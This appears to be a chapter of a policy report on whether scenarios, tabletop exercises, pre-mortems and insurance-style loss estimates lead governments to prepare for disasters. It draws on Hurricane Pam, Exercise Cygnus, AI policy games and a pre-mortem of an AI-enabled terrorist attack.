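Novels and films have sometimes influenced governments more visibly than planning workshops have. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) recall that President Bill Clinton increased spending on defences against biological attack after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller with a biologically implausible plot. A story can therefore prompt action before a crisis even if it is unrealistic.

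Montgomery and Nelson's main worry is that detail makes a story more convincing and less probable at the same time. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge two events together to be likelier than one of them alone, if the first seems to explain the second. This is impossible, because the second event can also happen without the first. Long stories make the problem worse. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is:

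0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent

Each step seems likely, so a reader may well think the whole story is too. The same arithmetic applies to *AI 2027*, but it doesn't show that superhuman AI is unlikely to arrive by the end of 2027, since many other sequences of events could lead to it.

Frightening scenarios can also draw attention away from ordinary ones. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for a surprise attack encouraged the government to keep weapons ready to fire at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. Similarly, AI policymakers who plan only for a rogue superintelligence could neglect fraud or insecure hospital computers.

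People who write scenarios usually reply that they aren't making predictions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they deliberately include futures that may seem unlikely or extreme, so that readers will ask what they would do if one happened. Montgomery and Nelson don't think this is enough, because readers who get no probabilities can still treat one scenario as the most likely. This concern seems right, given how easily a single scenario influenced the transport experts.

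Montgomery and Nelson nevertheless support careful use of scenarios. They think it is better to examine invented futures deliberately than to let familiar stories shape people's judgement unnoticed. They advise governments to commission a varied set that includes commonplace futures, to involve technical experts and to avoid heroic assumptions, such as machine-learning methods that don't exist yet. The advice against heroic assumptions has a drawback, because in 2020 it would probably have excluded a scenario like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

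A single detailed story also has the advantage of being easier to check. Because *AI 2027* has dates, Naam and its own authors could compare it with events, as they did in November 2026. A set of scenarios that covers slow, steady and explosive progress is much harder to prove wrong. But detail can also make a story too persuasive, and a reader can partly guard against this by asking forecasters about the few events that matter to her decision. For the incident-reporting law, officials need to know how likely it is that criminals will soon be able to download a model as capable as the best private ones, rather than the probability of everything in Open Frontier.

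## Do simulation exercises and pre-mortems lead to earlier preparation?

A minister who reads a scenario about a cyberattack may not learn that she has no legal power to stop it. She is more likely to find out in a simulation exercise, where she has to respond to the attack. Exercises held before Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19 exposed serious weaknesses, but officials had fixed only some of them when the disasters began. Exercises about AI have exposed similar weaknesses, and there is little evidence on whether anyone has fixed them.

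### How a tabletop exercise runs

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a crisis to a group of people, who explain what they would do. Each person plays a role, often their own job. The group usually plays in turns, which may cover a few hours of a cyberattack or several months of a race to build AI. Between turns, the facilitator announces the consequences and adds problems, called injects. Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, mentions one in which the chief information officer is stuck in a lift. At the end, the group reviews its decisions and lists what needs fixing.

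Suppose a government rehearses an attack in which AI agents break into hospital computers from rented servers. In the first turn, the health minister asks the cloud company to shut the servers down. The company wants a legal order, and nobody at the table knows who can issue one. In the second turn, the facilitator announces that the same servers process a bank's payments, so a shutdown would stop people from buying food. By the end, the players have found three problems they could not have learned about from a forecast giving such an attack a 20 percent chance: a legal power was missing, nobody had a regulator's phone number, and they faced a choice between hospitals and banks that they had never considered.

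An exercise is much less useful for predicting what will happen, because the facilitator decides which responses work. It can also waste time if the organisation has no clear aim. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley that such organisations end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". A white paper that Hurley cites recommends deciding beforehand how to judge success, for example by how quickly the players alert the right people.

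### Rehearsals for Katrina and COVID-19

In July 2004 about 300 federal, state and local officials spent five days in Louisiana planning for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that floods New Orleans and kills more than 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The US health department ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019 with other federal agencies and 12 states. In its scenario, influenza spreads from China and kills 586,000 Americans.

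Official reviews later confirmed many of the problems that players found in these exercises. House and Senate committees examined the response to Katrina in 2006, and Britain's COVID-19 inquiry reported on the country's preparations in 2024. The exercises were not accurate forecasts, because Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people and the virus that arrived in 2020 was not influenza.

| Exercise | Problem | Position when disaster struck |
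|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | A million people would have to leave by road | Louisiana had improved its traffic plan |
| Hurricane Pam | About 100,000 people in New Orleans had no car | The state transport department had no plan to move them |
| Exercise Cygnus | Ministers would need emergency powers | Officials had drafted a bill |
| Exercise Cygnus | Social care could not absorb patients sent home from hospital | Work was unfinished |
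| Crimson Contagion | Agencies disagreed about who would lead | Still unclear |
| Crimson Contagion | The country could not make enough masks and other supplies | Still a shortage |

Officials finished the tasks that were cheap and that one organisation could do alone. A small team of lawyers could draft the British bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. Moving 100,000 people requires buses, drivers and shelters, which belong to different organisations. Louisiana's transport department had accepted this job a few months before Katrina, but its head told Senate investigators that the department had made no plans. A shortage of money had also delayed follow-up workshops for the Pam exercise.

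The British government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus by June 2020, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In the United States, Crimson Contagion ended about four months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the new disease, leaving far too little time to build mask factories.

The Pam exercise doesn't fully explain the better traffic plan either. Louisiana revised the plan after Hurricane Ivan, a near-miss in September 2004, caused long traffic jams that reinforced the exercise's lesson.

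An exercise can also leave a wrong assumption in place. Cygnus began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic, when the virus was already widespread, so participants practised coping with mass illness instead of preventing it. The inquiry criticised Britain for preparing mainly for influenza and giving too little thought to stopping a virus from spreading.

People remember these three exercises because a similar disaster followed. Like the lists of ignored warnings, they therefore can't show how often officials fail to act on good advice.

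### Games about AI

Intelligence Rising, one of the older games about AI policy, began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and gained firmer rules the following year. Players represent the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports the facilitators' conclusions from 43 games. Players often reached international agreements and then struggled to keep them, and unexpected crises changed the course of the race. The facilitators also concluded that AI can destabilise societies well before it becomes radically transformative. But these are their impressions of their own game, and its rules may have produced some of the patterns.

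Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises before they published *AI 2027*. The players included AI researchers and policy specialists, and one person played the AI systems. The exercises helped the group work out how companies and governments might react to each other. They also have a very indirect link to a law, through the footnote in California's analysis of SB 53.

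The RAND Corporation has run a larger series called "Day After AGI". For its *Infinite Potential* report on what it calls societal warfare, RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, with players that included former federal officials. In the scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about job losses and unsafe AI, and the campaign ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. They also found poor communication between federal and state officials, a problem that had also come up in Crimson Contagion. RAND recommends settling who has authority and writing playbooks before a crisis.

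Another report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series covers 26 games, including some about losing control of AI. RAND bases these reports on observations and players' feedback, which are good evidence of what the players thought was missing but don't show whether any agency later supplied it. Like Cygnus, the games start after prevention has failed, so players get more practice at responding than at deciding whether to restrict a model beforehand.

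American government exercises have had more practical aims. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for four hours to rehearse responding to an attack on an AI system. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes it as the federal government's first such exercise with companies. The exercise was meant to inform a guide to sharing information during AI incidents, which the agency published in January 2025. Members of two House committees and their staff have since simulated AI-assisted cyberattacks on American ports, railways and airports during an imagined crisis over Taiwan, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*.

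The largest result is Project ARIA, a programme to speed up the US Army's adoption of AI. The Army used a September 2025 exercise with about 15 chief executives to launch it. A second exercise in April 2026 focused on defending Army networks against an enemy that used AI. According to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, which came from the Army's own press office, the Army intends to test promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

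The cybersecurity agency and the Army already wanted the result and had the authority and money to produce it. Project ARIA might have gone ahead without any game. The programme also aims to increase the use of AI, so it provides little evidence about whether an exercise would persuade a government to restrict AI, which would mean overruling companies and accepting slower progress.

A better test would be to run the same exercise twice, a year apart, with new players the second time so that they couldn't simply remember the answer. If the first group needed three hours to find someone with the power to shut down a server and the second needed ten minutes, the government would know it had fixed something.

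### Imagining that the plan has failed

A pre-mortem is quicker than a simulation exercise and needs no facilitator to invent a crisis turn by turn. The leader of a team asks everyone to imagine that their plan has failed completely. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why. They then read out their reasons in turn and change the plan to deal with the most serious ones. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the method, hoped it would help people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

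Klein claimed in Harvard Business Review in 2007 that imagining that an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for it by 30 percent. The figure, which consultants have repeated ever since, comes from a 1989 study of this "prospective hindsight" by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. The study didn't measure whether the reasons were correct, because participants explained hypothetical events that had no true causes to check against. Participants who treated the outcome as certain gave more reasons, and more concrete ones. Whether they imagined the event in the past or the future mattered much less.

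More reasons may still help, because a team can only guard against a failure that somebody mentions. In 2010 Klein and two colleagues asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for an influenza epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing its advantages and disadvantages. Lower confidence is an improvement if people were overconfident, as they often are, but the experiment didn't test whether a revised plan would have worked better.

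### A pre-mortem of an AI-enabled attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, applies the pre-mortem to a disaster instead of a project. In it, Stephen Casper and three colleagues ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major attack. They offer two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. Unlike a team running a pre-mortem on its own project, they can't change the plans they criticise.

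An attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. Casper says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that these thresholds come from laws on frontier AI, and California's SB 53 uses the same numbers. The thresholds make the predictions easier to check, but they exclude both the espionage campaign of 2025 and the attack on Hugging Face.

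Casper expects the attack to be cyber, biological or chemical, though he is less certain about the last two because there is less public research on them. He predicts that the attackers will use either a poorly safeguarded closed model, which is available only through its developer, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. He thinks open models lag about six months behind closed ones, and that an open model might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by around Christmas 2026.

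The prediction about models rules out only an attack that uses a closed model with good safeguards. After an attack, people will be tempted to describe any safeguards that failed as poor, so the prediction is a fair test only if someone defines good safeguards beforehand.

Casper's recommendations offer a starting point for a definition. He wants developers of closed models to keep some dangerous research out of the training data, train the models thoroughly to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask and what the models do, and restrict suspicious users. He thinks these measures together would make a model very secure, though not perfectly so. Keeping dangerous research out of the training data means giving up some useful capability, because a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help with dangerous experiments.

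These measures would do much less for open models, whose developers can't see how people use them and whose users can remove the safeguards. Casper says about 15,000 models with their refusals removed are available on Hugging Face. If he is right about where the danger lies, frontier AI laws that mostly require developers to assess their own models leave much of it unaddressed. Governments would also need to strengthen the likely targets' defenses, which would help no matter which model the attackers used.

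The pre-mortem's second aim is to improve decisions after an attack. Casper hopes to speed up "a more-informed discussion in the aftermath", so that a similar attack doesn't happen a second or third time. This would make politicians less likely to respond to the first shock by fixing the wrong problem, as Leicht worries they will. An inquiry that already had a list of plausible mistakes could check each one within days, and might find, for example, that a distributor was at fault rather than the developer.

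Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a republished Axios report, describes AI company executives privately planning for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack. Much of the work is educating members of Congress. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the laws Washington would turn to after a catastrophe. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

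Companies can legitimately have proposals ready, and they know the technology better than most legislators. But policy windows are short, and a Congress in a hurry may take whatever draft is most readily available. It would be safer if legislators also had drafts from people who don't sell AI. Whoever writes them, drafts prepared in advance speed up the response to a disaster but don't prevent it.

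Casper says recent events did not motivate the project. It is therefore an example, like the 2025 forecast of biological risk, of researchers acting because they expected harm, though they produced a paper rather than a safeguard.

### Putting a price on imaginary disasters

Games and pre-mortems don't usually produce an estimate of the damage, which officials need when deciding how much to spend on prevention. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed accounts of AI disasters and a group of insurance underwriters estimate the disasters' likelihood and cost. The two groups would work independently and repeat the process regularly. Keeping them separate seems wise, because someone who has spent months on a story is a poor judge of how likely it is.

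They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An estimate drawn from history covers only the first kind. Suppose AI-assisted attacks like those already seen cost $2 billion once every four years on average, and a collapse of cloud computing, which nobody has seen, would cost $100 billion once every 50 years. The average yearly losses are:

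Attacks already seen: $2 billion / 4 = $0.5 billion
Imagined collapse: $100 billion / 50 = $2 billion

An analyst who looked only at past attacks would miss four-fifths of this total, as well as the cost of anything nobody had thought of.

Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed a law under which the government shares the largest losses from terrorism with insurers. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and it now also asks them what an invented attack would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) reports that all but the smallest relevant insurers have to take part, and at least 90 percent respond. The 2026 scenario combines the destruction of data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. In another modelled case, an attack on nuclear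 power plants cost more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

*Dark Speculation* proposes a similar exercise for AI and argues that it would calm exaggerated fears as well as expose real dangers, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible disasters. In the existing exercise, insurers estimate what an attack would cost (L in the earlier decision rule) but not how likely it is (p), so an implausible disaster with an enormous cost isn't discounted. Underwriters in the proposed exercise would estimate probabilities too, but they have almost no past AI disasters to learn from and may be no better at this than other forecasters.

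Insurers could help more in estimating r, the share of the loss that a measure would avert. The Treasury could ask them to price the same attack on hospitals twice, once with today's computers and once with repaired ones. The difference would give Congress a rough idea of what the repairs were worth.

Insurers may not be able to price AI disasters well. Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Of the two, only a lack of expertise would hinder pricing, since an insurer can estimate a loss too large for it to pay. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has already estimated the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion. But PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic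 AI Risks* (2026) notes that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

Another problem is that insurers are writing broad exclusions for AI into their contracts. An insurer with such an exclusion would expect to pay little after an attack, even if its customers were ruined, so the Treasury would have to ask about uninsured losses too.

The Treasury could probably try the idea on a small scale without a new law by making an AI-assisted terrorist attack its next scenario. An accident like the one at Hugging Face would be harder to include because the programme is designed for terrorism.
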